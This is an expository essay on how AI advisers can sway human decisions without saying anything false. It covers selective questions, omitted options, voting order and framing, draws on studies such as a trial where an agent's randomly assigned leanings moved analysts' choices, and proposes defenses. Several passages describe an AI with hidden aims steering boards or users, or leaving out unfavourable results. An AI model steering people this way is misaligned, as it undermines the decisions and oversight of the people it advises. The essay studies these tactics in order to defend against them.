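# Defenses against AI Agenda and Framing Influence over Human Decisions

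## What an AI can still influence when its results are certified

An AI system can steer human decisions without ever giving a false answer, through agenda influence and framing influence. Agenda influence comes from choosing which questions, results or options reach the decision-maker, and in what order. Framing influence comes from how a true result is worded, emphasized or explained. Both matter most to people who consult an AI that is more capable than they are and whose goals they cannot judge. These people can guard against false answers by accepting only certified results, which are outputs they can verify without trusting the AI. The standard example is a mathematical proof that a computer checks step by step. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue for relying on such results because no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and checking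 a proof takes little computation.

### What the check establishes

A proof shows that a statement follows from certain assumptions. Suppose a river authority must protect a town of 100 homes. Its three-member board can raise the levees (L), restore the floodplain upstream so that it holds more water (F), or buy out the most endangered homes and move the residents (B). The board consults an AI whose goals it cannot verify, so it accepts only certified results about cost and flood risk. One certified result is that raised levees keep 80 of the 100 homes dry in a flood that crests at five metres.

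The proof passes the checker, so the board can rely on the inference. But the board still does not know whether a five-metre flood is the right one to plan for, or whether the calculation wrongly treats the old levee foundations as sound. It also does not know how the other two options would fare in the same flood, because the AI has shown it nothing about them.

According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026), a proof that a computer system is secure guarantees real security only under four conditions that the proof does not establish. The checker must accept only genuine proofs. The mathematical theory behind it must be consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction. The definitions must capture what people mean by the words, and the model must fit the system that people run. The levee result depends on the same conditions. Its definition of "dry"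 might include a home with a metre of water in the cellar, and its model of the river might omit a real culvert.

Proof checkers sometimes fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that appeared to pass in Lean, a widely used language for computer-checked proofs, because of a bug that Lean's developers have since fixed. But people can run a proof through a second, independently written checker, and mathematicians have studied the consistency of their standard theories for a century. A mismatch between the model and the river is harder to catch because it is specific to this river and no derivation inside the model can reveal it. As Kang and Kim note, someone has to compare the model with the river from outside the model.

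*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) builds this dependence into its definition of a safety guarantee. The guarantee depends on a world model, which describes how the AI system's surroundings behave, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The model need not be complete, but it should cover every effect relevant to the specification, and somebody has to decide which effects those are. If the river authority's specification covers only the town, a levee that pushes water onto the next town downstream will pass.

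### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even in pure mathematics, where a model doesn't have to match the physical world, a formal statement can fail to express the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers in Lean, in 13 versions with about 10,000 problems in total. Automated checks raised 4,833 findings. Many are warnings that a person would still have to judge, and the versions overlap, so the total is not an error rate. For 398 findings, though, the checks mechanically confirmed a fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem, or assumptions that nothing can satisfy and from which any conclusion follows.

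Some faults come from conventions of the language. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A board that asked for "benefits minus costs" in natural numbers would see a project that loses money reported as breaking even.

In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes how a similar convention caused an error in a project on prime numbers. An AI coding assistant translated an inequality into Lean, where whole-number division turned $n^{3/2}$ into $n^1$. Tao did not review the translation carefully enough, and the AI prover AlphaProof very quickly produced a valid proof of the wrong inequality. Tao expected the error to come to light eventually, when someone tried to use the result in a later step of the project. A river authority that uses a result to build a levee may have no later step that would reveal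 such an error.

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends letting the verifier check the answer and the human check the question. A theorem's statement is usually short even when its proof runs to hundreds of pages, so the human's share of the work stays manageable. That share is also indispensable, because Miranda considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof at all. Careful reading protects the board against bad statements it receives, but it does not help with statements that never reach the board.

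### Four channels

Even if the board reads every certified statement closely and each one means what it appears to mean, the AI can still influence the decision through the questions asked, the results reported, the options listed, and the wording and explanation.

The AI can first influence which question the board asks, and this may matter most. If it proposes comparing the options by cost per protected home over thirty years, levees may look best, but buyouts may look best over a hundred years with rebuilding included. Once the board has settled on a question, the AI can prove many relevant facts and report only some, such as how the levees perform in a five-metre flood but not in the six-metre flood that overtops them. It can also influence the list of options. It might never mention floodplain restoration, or it might split the levee plan into four variants that fill most of the page.

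Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, gives an everyday example. A user asks an AI assistant for a restaurant, and the assistant asks whether they want meat or fish, whether the place should be elegant or informal, and what their budget is. Each question is reasonable, but by the end the user feels that the assistant chose the restaurant. Banchio also stresses that this influence is limited, because the user makes the final choice and the assistant has to steer without fully knowing what the user likes.

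Influence over questions, results and options is agenda influence, while the remaining channel, wording and explanation, gives an AI framing influence. Researchers distinguish two kinds of frame. Equivalence frames are two wordings that state the same fact, such as "80 of 100 homes stay dry" and "20 of 100 homes flood". *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) points out that a change of scale can also create equivalence frames. For example, a flood levy of 10 dollars a month is also one of 120 dollars a year. Emphasis frames stress different true considerations, so their content differs. One summary of the levee plan might focus on the homes it protects, and another on the wetland it destroys.

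Framing influence is easier to detect with equivalence frames than with emphasis frames. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) connects equivalence frames to a minimal standard called preference invariance, which holds that people's preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of how a choice is worded. People often fall short of it. In one experiment, support for a disease-control program fell from 72 to 22 percent when "200 people will be saved" became "400 people will die". A board that approves the levees under "80 stay dry" and rejects them under "20 flood" has also made a mistake in at least one of those decisions. Emphasis frames can't be tested as cleanly, because a member who turns against the levees after hearing about the wetland may have learned something relevant.

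Equivalence frames do not always convey the same information. Brugman, drawing on work by Sher and McKenzie, observes that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent wordings can reveal which side the speaker favors. Listeners may be sensible to take that hint from a trusted colleague, but the board has little reason to follow it when it comes from an AI whose goals nobody can vouch for.

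### How the order of votes can pick the winner

Agenda influence can decide the outcome even when every option is available and every relevant fact is certified. Suppose three board members rank three options from best to worst: the first ranks them L, F, B; the second F, B, L; and the third B, L, F. They vote between two options, then between the winner and the remaining option. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) calls this the amendment procedure, and both the US Congress and the British Parliament use it.

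The AI suggests settling first between floodplain restoration and buyouts. The first and second members prefer F, so F wins by two votes to one. F then meets L, which the first and third members prefer, and the board raises the levees. Other orders give other results:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| F against B | F, 2 to 1 | F against L | L, 2 to 1 |
| L against B | B, 2 to 1 | B against F | F, 2 to 1 |
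| L against F | L, 2 to 1 | L against B | B, 2 to 1 |

The majority preferences here form a cycle in which L beats F, F beats B, and B beats L. The option introduced last wins, because the only option that could beat it has already lost to the other one. An adviser who wants levees therefore only has to introduce them last. Levees then win even though every member votes honestly and two of the three prefer buyouts.

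An adviser who sets the order of votes can still get the levees chosen when members think ahead. With F against B first and L last, the second member can foresee that a vote for F leads to L, the outcome she likes least. She votes for B instead, and B goes on to beat L. But an adviser who expects such foresight can put L against B first and F last. The third member then sees that her favorite, B, would go on to lose to F, which she likes least, so she votes for L, and the levees win.

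*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) analyzes an agenda setter who can choose each proposal as the voting proceeds. When voters look ahead, she can do better than a setter who must announce the whole order in advance. In one worked example, she makes the same sequence of proposals that would work best on voters who never look ahead. An AI that advises a board in conversation is in much the same position, because it hears each reaction before it suggests the next comparison.

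Plott and Levine studied this sort of control in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), prompted by a vote at their own flying club on which aircraft to own. They both had preferences about the outcome and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that, within some range of circumstances, control of the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision, but they did not know the boundaries of that range.

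An AI that chooses the order of pairwise votes appears to have little room to change the winner. Bredereck and colleagues took 135 sets of real rankings and computed how many options, apart from the original winner, could win under some order if everyone voted sincerely. In the 108 sets with three or four options, none could. In the 27 larger sets, an average of 3.5 percent of the other options could. Reordering changes nothing exactly when one option beats every rival head to head. Order matters more when members consider options one at a time and accept the first that a majority prefers to everything still to come. Under that procedure, the averages were 15.7 percent for the smaller sets and 8.1 percent for the larger.

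So the river board's circle shows what can happen, but it is probably uncommon. The figures from real rankings are also based on a fixed list of options, while an AI that writes the list can change it. Leaving out an option can change the outcome even when there is no circle. If two of the three members rank floodplain restoration (F) first, F wins every pairwise vote in any order, but the board will not choose it if it isn't on the list.

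### Influence without intent, and influence worth having

An AI can have this influence without pursuing a hidden aim, just as nobody set out to distort Tao's inequality. Some question has to open the discussion, some option has to come first, and a summary that leads with the 80 dry homes cannot also lead with the 20 flooded ones. A system that habitually lists engineering works before land purchases could sway the board as much as one that does so deliberately.

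Some of this influence is the reason for consulting a stronger AI at all. It may know more hydrology than the board and see that the board has asked a poor question, for example because the levees would worsen flooding downstream. Banchio describes the same steering as remarkably effective when the assistant's aims match the user's, but when they diverge, it leads away from what the user wants. A board could let the AI prove only statements the board wrote beforehand. That would stop the AI from choosing the questions, but the board would also lose its help in deciding what is worth proving, which is often the harder part of the work.

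Five proposed defenses try to limit the influence without losing all of the advice. The first addresses the choice of questions by letting people or a trusted model set them. A trusted model is a weaker AI that people have better grounds to rely on than the stronger AI it helps to question. The second compares the answers of independent advisors, AI systems that answer the same question without seeing one another's answers. This can expose results and options that one of them left out. The third, an invariance check, addresses wording by testing whether the board's decision stays the same when someone rewords or reframes the same result. The fourth is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing positions and answer each other, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Debate addresses emphasis and explanation. The fifth, an omission audit, searches for relevant options, questions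 or facts that the AI did not present, and addresses gaps in all three parts of the agenda.

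## How much selective or framed AI advice moves human decisions

An AI that says nothing false can still determine most of the choices in an expert's analysis if it argues for one side. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial with 50 professional analysts. On four choices of method, the analysts took the option their AI favored 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the trial on 27 October 2026. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that people who hand work to an AI usually assume they keep the important decisions. They expect the AI to write the code and run the numbers while they decide what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence, which are the kinds of decisions the trial examined.

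### Four choices of method and a coin flip

The researchers recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 11 chose to work without AI. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), 90 percent of the 50 rated themselves proficient or expert, and all 50 had passed a test of causal inference.

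Each analyst advised the board of a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative sold its members an advisory service, and about 40 percent had signed up. The board wanted to extend the service to everyone if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, and otherwise to stop it. The board had not said how to measure productivity, so the analysts had to choose a measure and make three other decisions about method. Each decision could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. The analysts then recommended extending the service, ending it or trying it for another year.

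For each analyst and decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The agent raised the decision when the analysis reached it and made the best honest case for its option. The researchers told it not to invent data or hide unfavorable results, and to back down if the evidence contradicted its position. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. Because the agent's side was chosen at random, the analysts' own opinions cannot explain why they agreed with it so often.

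| Decision | The two options | Analysts who took the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or larger producers count more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Change since enrollment set against change on other farms, or a direct comparison adjusted for known differences | 82% |
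| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

The 86 percent is the average of these four figures, and it includes analysts who would have chosen the agent's option anyway. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore registered a stricter measure as their main test. They defined the agent's effect as $p_A - p_B$, where $p_A$ is the share of analysts who choose option A when the agent favors A, and $p_B$ is the share who choose A when the agent favors B. The effect is 0 if the agent makes no difference and 1 if everyone always follows it. It averaged 72 percentage points over the four decisions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 83.

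The two figures are the same result on different scales. With a fair coin, the expected rate of agreement is $(1 + p_A - p_B)/2$, so an effect of 0.72 gives 0.86. The 72-point effect compares two opposed advisers, since every agent in the trial leaned one way or the other. Whatever the analysts would have chosen with a neutral agent, the two leans moved them away from it by an average of 36 points each, which is still a large effect for a few paragraphs of honest argument.

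### Analysts who already had a view

In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. Analysts switched 60 percent of the time when the agent opposed their preference and 6 percent of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes on the background material and wrote a detailed plan before bringing in the agent. According to 凤凰网, the agent wrote the code for the plan, then argued for changing two of the plan's decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

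A prior view did seem to offer some protection. The gap between 60 and 6 percent corresponds to an estimated effect of 53 points, compared with 72 points across all decisions. But 38 cases are few, and stating a preference early was not randomly assigned. Analysts who did so may have cared or known more about the decision, and that may have protected them rather than the act of stating a view.

Fifty analysts made four decisions each, about 200 in all, and in roughly four out of five of these the analyst had not stated a preference before the agent did. Some analysts may have had a preference and kept it to themselves. Others probably formed their view during the work, as Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report on the trial, suggests. An expert who has no position yet and hears a good case for one option can adopt it before giving the alternative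 much thought.

### A weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on what the analysts finally told the board. A fifth coin flip determined whether it favored extending the service or ending it. Extension was recommended by 54 percent of analysts when the agent favored it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favored ending the service.

That difference may be due to chance. The researchers' registered test covered the whole recommendation, including the middle option of another trial period, and gave an effect of 17 points. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a p-value of 0.037 before adjustment and 0.069 in the main model, which adjusts for participants' characteristics. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent had no effect, and the conventional threshold is below 0.05. Both values come from one-tailed tests,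 which count only results in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them, putting both above 0.05. The researchers also estimated that the agent's lean made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy at odds with their own estimate, but this evidence is weaker still, with a p-value of 0.110.

When the analysts wrote their recommendation, they already had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with. Herdağdelen and colleagues reasoned that this left little room for judgment, since an estimate of 6 percent exceeds a threshold of 3 to 4 percent whatever the agent's position. But the agent's earlier arguments had helped produce the estimate. The researchers tried to predict the recommendations from the four coin flips on method alone. Excluding analysts who chose the middle option, they predicted 82 percent of recommendations correctly, compared with 61 percent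 for always guessing the more common one. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs to be repeated. If the result holds, the agent influenced the conclusion mostly through choices that the analysts had made an hour earlier and may have regarded as technical.

The river authority's board could likewise resist an AI that openly urges levees, but still choose them because of a measure it accepted earlier. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, makes the general point that choices such as which measure to use can change a recommendation even when the code and calculations are correct.

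### Whether people notice

After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked why they had chosen one option over the other, 77 percent used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and 15 percent mentioned the agent. Fifty-two percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more credit.

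Analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions were also about as confident in their conclusions as those who had departed from it at least once. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on it), the first group averaged 71 and the second 73.

The questionnaire answers do not show that most of the analysts were unaware of the influence, because the questionnaire asked for reasons, and a person can give a reason without saying where it came from. People often repeat a convincing argument without crediting the colleague they learned it from. Some analysts may also have gone along with the advice to finish the job, then given the only justification they had. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or merely complied. In either case, the participants' accounts do not reveal the influence,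 and Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture.

Professional experience does not reliably help people recognize what has swayed them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but the prices influenced their judgments as strongly as those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had affected them, while the agents largely denied it and cited the property's features, the neighborhood and their professional judgment.

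A reviewer who sees only the finished analysis may not notice a slant either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents different personas and had them analyze the same data on the same question, in four fields that included public health and political science. The agents' conclusions diverged, and often opposed each other, in line with their personas' beliefs. Yet 78 percent of the reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts. Each report may be defensible by itself, but it does not show reviewers which other defensible reports could have been written from the same data.

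### Deference or reasonable persuasion

TecnoAndroid argues that the 86 percent does not show a surrender of judgment, because both options were sound, the agent argued honestly, and people can follow a convincing argument without giving up their independence. An analyst with no strong reason to prefer yield per hectare loses nothing obvious by accepting a good case for yield per unit of cost.

The objection may be right that no analyst's choice, judged on its own, was a mistake. But the coin decided which good case each analyst heard, and an analyst who heard the other case would usually have chosen the other option. The cooperative's board would then have received a recommendation that depended heavily on coin flips it didn't know about. With a real adviser, the AI's leanings decide which case the analyst hears. If many teams use models with the same leanings, their conclusions may agree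 without being independent.

Human experts working alone are not a neutral standard, because their own leanings influence the same choices. Miao and colleagues compared their agents with 42 human research teams that had analyzed the same dataset on immigration. The human teams' estimates differed along ideological lines, and the agents reproduced 72 percent of that gap. When the evidence supports two answers, the analyst's assumptions will decide between them. The board of a river authority can at least ask its own engineers about their assumptions, and can replace those engineers.

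### When advice moves people more or less

The researchers strengthened the agents' leans so they could measure the effect, and they tested only one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The influence may be weaker in everyday work, depending on the expert's own views, how clearly the task is defined and how the model behaves. But an AI with its own aims might push just as hard, and it could also leave out unfavorable results, which the researchers did not allow. The 72-point figure could therefore as easily be too low as too high for the case that the five defenses address.

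One-sided argument is probably a large part of the explanation, but the trial cannot show how large, because no analyst worked with an agent that argued for both options. It also cannot separate how persuasive the arguments were from how convenient it was to accept them, since the agent was writing the code and agreeing with it was the quickest way forward.

No real farm depended on the recommendation, but evidence from a different kind of task suggests that higher stakes would not help much. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, with 3,132 participants in all. People answered difficult questions and could choose to say "I don't know." The AI's hints were deliberately wrong. When the hints were on the screen, people chose "I don't know" far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their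 confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalizing wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly.

Those questions had right answers, but people still got them wrong. A right answer protects the decision-maker only if somebody checks it. A board that accepts only certified results would have rejected the false hints, provided that a proof or calculation could settle the questions. Certification would not have protected the board in the analysts' task, where both options were legitimate and there was no error to find. The analysts' final step fell between these cases, because the board's threshold gave them something to compare their estimate with, without making either recommendation correct. The agent's direct influence was weakest at that step.

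### How often steering happens in ordinary use

The trial shows how much people shift when an AI tries to influence them, but not how often AIs try to. The closest large-scale figures come from a separate Anthropic study of a more harmful kind of influence. One of the company's models rated about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. The ratings covered whether an exchange could make users' beliefs less accurate, leave them with value judgments that were not really theirs, or lead them to act against their own values.

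About 1 in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for distorting the user's beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 for distorting value judgments, and about 1 in 6,000 for distorting actions. Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. These rates measure potential rather than confirmed harm, because the researchers saw only the conversations and not what happened afterwards. The chatbot rarely initiated the influence. Users typically asked what they should do, or asked for a message they could send, and it complied.

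The low rates of severe cases are weak evidence about the influence that Herdağdelen and colleagues measured. Anthropic first filtered out purely technical conversations such as coding help, which may well have removed sessions like those of the 50 analysts. Even if those sessions had been kept, an honest argument for a sound statistical method would hardly count as distortion. Nobody has yet measured how often AI systems sway such choices in everyday professional work.

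The study does add to the evidence on whether people notice when AI advice misleads them. Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on distorted value judgments or had sent messages that did not reflect their own values. Users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated the conversations favorably. People who leave ratings may differ from other users, but the pattern suggests that satisfaction with advice is a poor test of whether it has misled someone.

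### The benefits of the agent and some untested remedies

A defense that made people give up the AI altogether might prevent slanted analyses but lead to slower work and more serious errors. The 50 analysts who used the agent took a median of 65 minutes, and three of them made serious errors of method. The 11 who worked without it took a median of 90 minutes, and six made such errors. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, notes that the 11 had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average, so the trial cannot show how much of the difference was due to the agent.

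Herdağdelen and colleagues propose three remedies. The agent could set out the arguments for both options, it could ask for the expert's opinion before giving its own, and organizations could decide in advance which decisions people must make themselves. The trial tested none of them. The 38 cases in which analysts had already stated a view bear indirectly on the second remedy and are not encouraging, because analysts still gave up their view 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed. Writing an opinion down first would at least let a board see afterwards which decisions had changed and ask why.

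Turner suggests giving the AI standing instructions to point out each choice of method and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before he puts his name to an analysis, he also wants to be able to say how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. In the cooperative's case, the board would then learn that the service passes under one measure of productivity and fails under another. This would help only with the choices the AI points out, and an AI with a stake in the outcome could leave out a choice that matters to the result.

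## Letting people or a trusted model set the questions

An AI has less influence over a decision if people set the questions before it produces any output. In Anthropic's trial, the analysts faced each choice of method when the agent raised it and argued for one option. The river authority's board could make such choices at an earlier meeting, then bring in the stronger AI to answer questions rather than suggest them.

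### The procedure

Researchers have tested several parts of this defense, though apparently not all of them together. For the river authority, it could work like this:

1. The board writes down the decision it has to make, the deadline, and what will happen if it rejects every plan.
2. It chooses its criteria and says how to measure them. "Flood protection" might mean the number of homes that stay dry in floods of five, six and seven metres.
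3. Each member privately notes which option they favor, why, and what evidence would change their mind.
4. The board writes its questions and applies each one to every option. If it asks how levees perform in a six-metre flood, it asks the same about floodplain restoration and buyouts.
5. A trusted model reads the list and suggests additions, which the board accepts or rejects.
6. The stronger AI answers the listed questions and nothing else, with certified results where possible.
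7. The stronger AI may put questions of its own on a separate list, without answers or arguments. The board opens that list only after it has reached a provisional decision.

The private notes in step 3 let the board ask which answer changed a member's mind and whether that answer deserved so much weight. Members can still be persuaded after writing them, since many analysts in Anthropic's trial dropped a preference they had already stated.

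### What the right to propose is worth

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much a proposer gains when nobody else may make proposals. Their proposer is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants to spend as much as possible. Voters can only accept or reject the official's budget, and if they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the official does not control.

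Suppose the deciding member of the river board wants to spend 50 million dollars, and dislikes a budget more the further it is from 50 in either direction. If the fallback is 20, rejecting the proposal leaves her 30 short of her ideal. A budget of 80 is also 30 away, so she will accept anything up to 80, and the official proposes 80. With a fallback of 45 she would be only 5 short, and the limit drops to 55. In general, if her ideal is $m$ and the fallback $q$ is below it, the largest budget that passes is

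$$m + (m - q) = 2m - q.$$

Each million added to the fallback reduces the amount the official can get by a million. Once the fallback reaches 50 million, the official cannot raise spending.

If the member can propose a budget of 50 herself, the official's advantage disappears, because she prefers 50 to 80 whatever the fallback is. The official had that advantage from being the only one who could make an offer, not from secret knowledge, since the voters in this model know exactly what they are voting on.

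In an example from Romer and Rosenthal that resembles the levee decision, a highway department asks three voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. If the new bridge is worth building, its best size under standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't depend on how bad the old bridge is. But the worse the old bridge, the more money the department can get. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a new one that all three consider too expensive. An AI could similarly exploit the board's fear of having no levee plan by presenting a single plan just before the flood season.

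School budgets in Oregon provided a real-world test of the theory. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected the proposed budget often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The first step of the procedure therefore provides some of the protection. If the board's own engineers have a tolerable repair plan ready, the board can reject the AI's plan and use theirs.

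A good fallback helps less against a proposer who can keep making offers. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* proves that such a proposer can get her favorite outcome from any starting point when the range of possible policies is rich enough, as when a group divides up money. This works only on a group whose members want different things, since a single decider would refuse anything worse than the status quo. A fixed list of questions prevents the AI from making a series of offers to a divided board.

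Real boards also know less than Romer and Rosenthal's voters. Lupia (1992) modelled voters who are unsure what the proposer wants and who know the present situation better than the proposal. Their position is closer to that of someone consulting an AI. Lupia's analysis includes credible endorsements, and a trusted AI model that has examined a plan could perhaps supply one. The right to propose does little to help a board consider an option that none of its members has thought of, and an omission audit tries to find such options.

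### How an assistant steers by asking

An AI that makes no proposals can still steer people if it asks the questions. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, model an assistant that splits the remaining options into groups with each question. The user cannot yet inspect individual options. She learns only the average value of each group and picks the highest, and the questions continue until one option is left.

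Suppose the board values floodplain restoration at 10, levees at 6 and buyouts at 1. An assistant biased toward levees asks, "Would you like levees, or one of the other two?" The other two average 5.5, so the board chooses levees. If the assistant had asked about restoration first, the board would have compared 10 with an average of 3.5 and chosen restoration. Asking about buyouts first also leads to restoration, in two steps. The board answers sincerely every time, but the outcome depends on which option the assistant asks about first.

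Banchio and colleagues prove that this kind of steering can never leave the user with an option worth less than the average of the full set. The average here is about 5.7, so the assistant can get levees chosen but not buyouts.

An assistant that knew the user's values could always get its favorite among the options that meet this standard by asking a single question, "this one, or something else?" An assistant that doesn't know them may get almost nothing of what it could have had if it always asks in the same order. If it Instead picks the order at random, with suitable odds, it can guarantee itself on average at least $1/(n-1)$ of what it would get by knowing the user's values, where $n$ is the number of options, so with three options it can guarantee at least half.

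In this model, an assistant therefore steers a user best by randomizing its questions, though the user might take the variety as a sign that it has no plan. In his article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares an assistant with a fixed routine to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, a recommendation some customers will ignore.

The model supports two details of the board's procedure. Members should hide their private notes from the stronger AI, because an AI that knows what they value can pick the one question that will sway them. Applying every question to every option also lets the board compare the options individually instead of choosing between averages.

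*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested the effect of changing only the question an AI asked a simulated shopper. The AI asked which of two product features mattered more, and the shopper answered truthfully. A separate run of the same model, which was not told which product had a sponsor, then recommended one of the two products. Across 40 cases, it recommended the sponsored product 40 percent of the time after neutral questions. That rate did not change when Li told the questioner that the platform would profit from the sponsored product, but it rose to 70 percent when Li told the questioner to ask about that product's best feature and leave out its rival's. The shopper ended up worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

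A question can lead a shopper to a worse choice even when she answers truthfully. Suppose one pair of headphones is better on the feature she cares about most, another is more comfortable, and their batteries are equally good. If an AI system asks her only, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?", she will say comfort, and the system will recommend the second pair, although the first would suit her better. In Li's test, an AI judge that checked whether recommendations fitted the visible answers passed all 20 of the one-sided conversations it saw. A neutral follow-up question removed nearly all the harm. The shoppers were invented, and the questioner did harm only when explicitly instructed to, so the test shows that such questions can cause harm but not how often real assistants ask them.

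Users can also choose the first question themselves. *A Thirty-Token User Prompt Defeats Sponsored Recommendations in Twelve LLMs* tests a prompt of about thirty tokens (words or word fragments) that asks for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. With this prompt, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent on average across ten open-source models, and from 53 percent to zero across two older OpenAI models. But those models were promoting a sponsor's product, and an AI with its own aims might fill in the table selectively.

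### Following a chatbot's questions

People readily let a chatbot choose the next topic. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues, 2026), 15 people described their thinking aloud as they looked up health information with a chatbot built on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model. Eight relied on the chatbot's follow-up prompts to keep the conversation going, which could take them to topics they had not planned to explore. One participant had meant to ask more about treatment, but the chatbot asked about lifestyle, "and I just followed that instead." Another noticed the conversation drifting, stopped, and typed that treatment was the priority.

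A study of fifteen people with fictional symptoms cannot show how common this is, but it happened both to regular chatbot users and to people who had never used one. Ramesh and colleagues propose that users choose their goals at the start and keep them visible, while a small helper program checks with them when the conversation moves away from those goals. For one person using a chatbot, this serves much the same purpose as the board's list.

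Even well-meant questions can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the AI asked two clarifying questions before it answered. Two of the three answers each person received broke one of the stated requirements.

| | AI asked questions first | AI answered directly |
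|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer unchanged | 60% | 46% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 52% | 39% |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Average time spent reading the answer | 55 seconds | 81 seconds |

People were least careful about the subjects the AI had asked about. Among those who had received questions, 60 percent accepted an answer with an error on one of those subjects, compared with 43 percent when the error was on another subject. In the smart-lock task, for example, the AI could ask whether the buyer wanted to install the lock personally. The flawed answer respected that wish but had the lock arriving after two weeks, when the buyer needed it within one.

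The questions also made people feel better understood and more satisfied, and people made fewer requests based on their personal preferences, so some of the faster acceptance was justified. Zheng and colleagues cannot tell whether people relaxed because of the exchange itself or because the answer matched what they had just said. The experiment also doesn't show whether people relax in the same way when an AI answers questions they wrote themselves.

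### How exact a question has to be

A board that writes every question itself can still leave the AI a lot of freedom in how to answer. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents invented health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers stayed the same, but the description of the exposure changed from COVID-19 vaccination to alcohol or an unnamed "exposure X". The exposure was harmful in these data, but an agent could make the estimated harm shrink or disappear by adjusting for medical visits and medication that came after the exposure.

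Three of the four agents consistently found harm when the label was alcohol but not when it was vaccination, in line with beliefs that Yang had measured beforehand. Yang then made the question more exact for one of them, GLM-5.2:

| What the task specified | Found harm from "vaccination" | Found harm from "alcohol" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the exposure causes cancer | 12% | 100% | 88 points |
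| Also that the target is the total causal effect | 28% | 100% | 72 points |
| Also that visits and medication came after the exposure | 46% | 100% | 54 points |

Changing only the wording of the task nearly quadrupled the share of correct answers about the "vaccine". But even with the most exact wording, the agent was wrong more than half the time. The improvement also required whoever wrote the question to know already which adjustment was the trap. A board without a statistician would probably have stopped at the first row. Choosing a different model might have helped more, since the label made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts in this task, even without the extra guidance.

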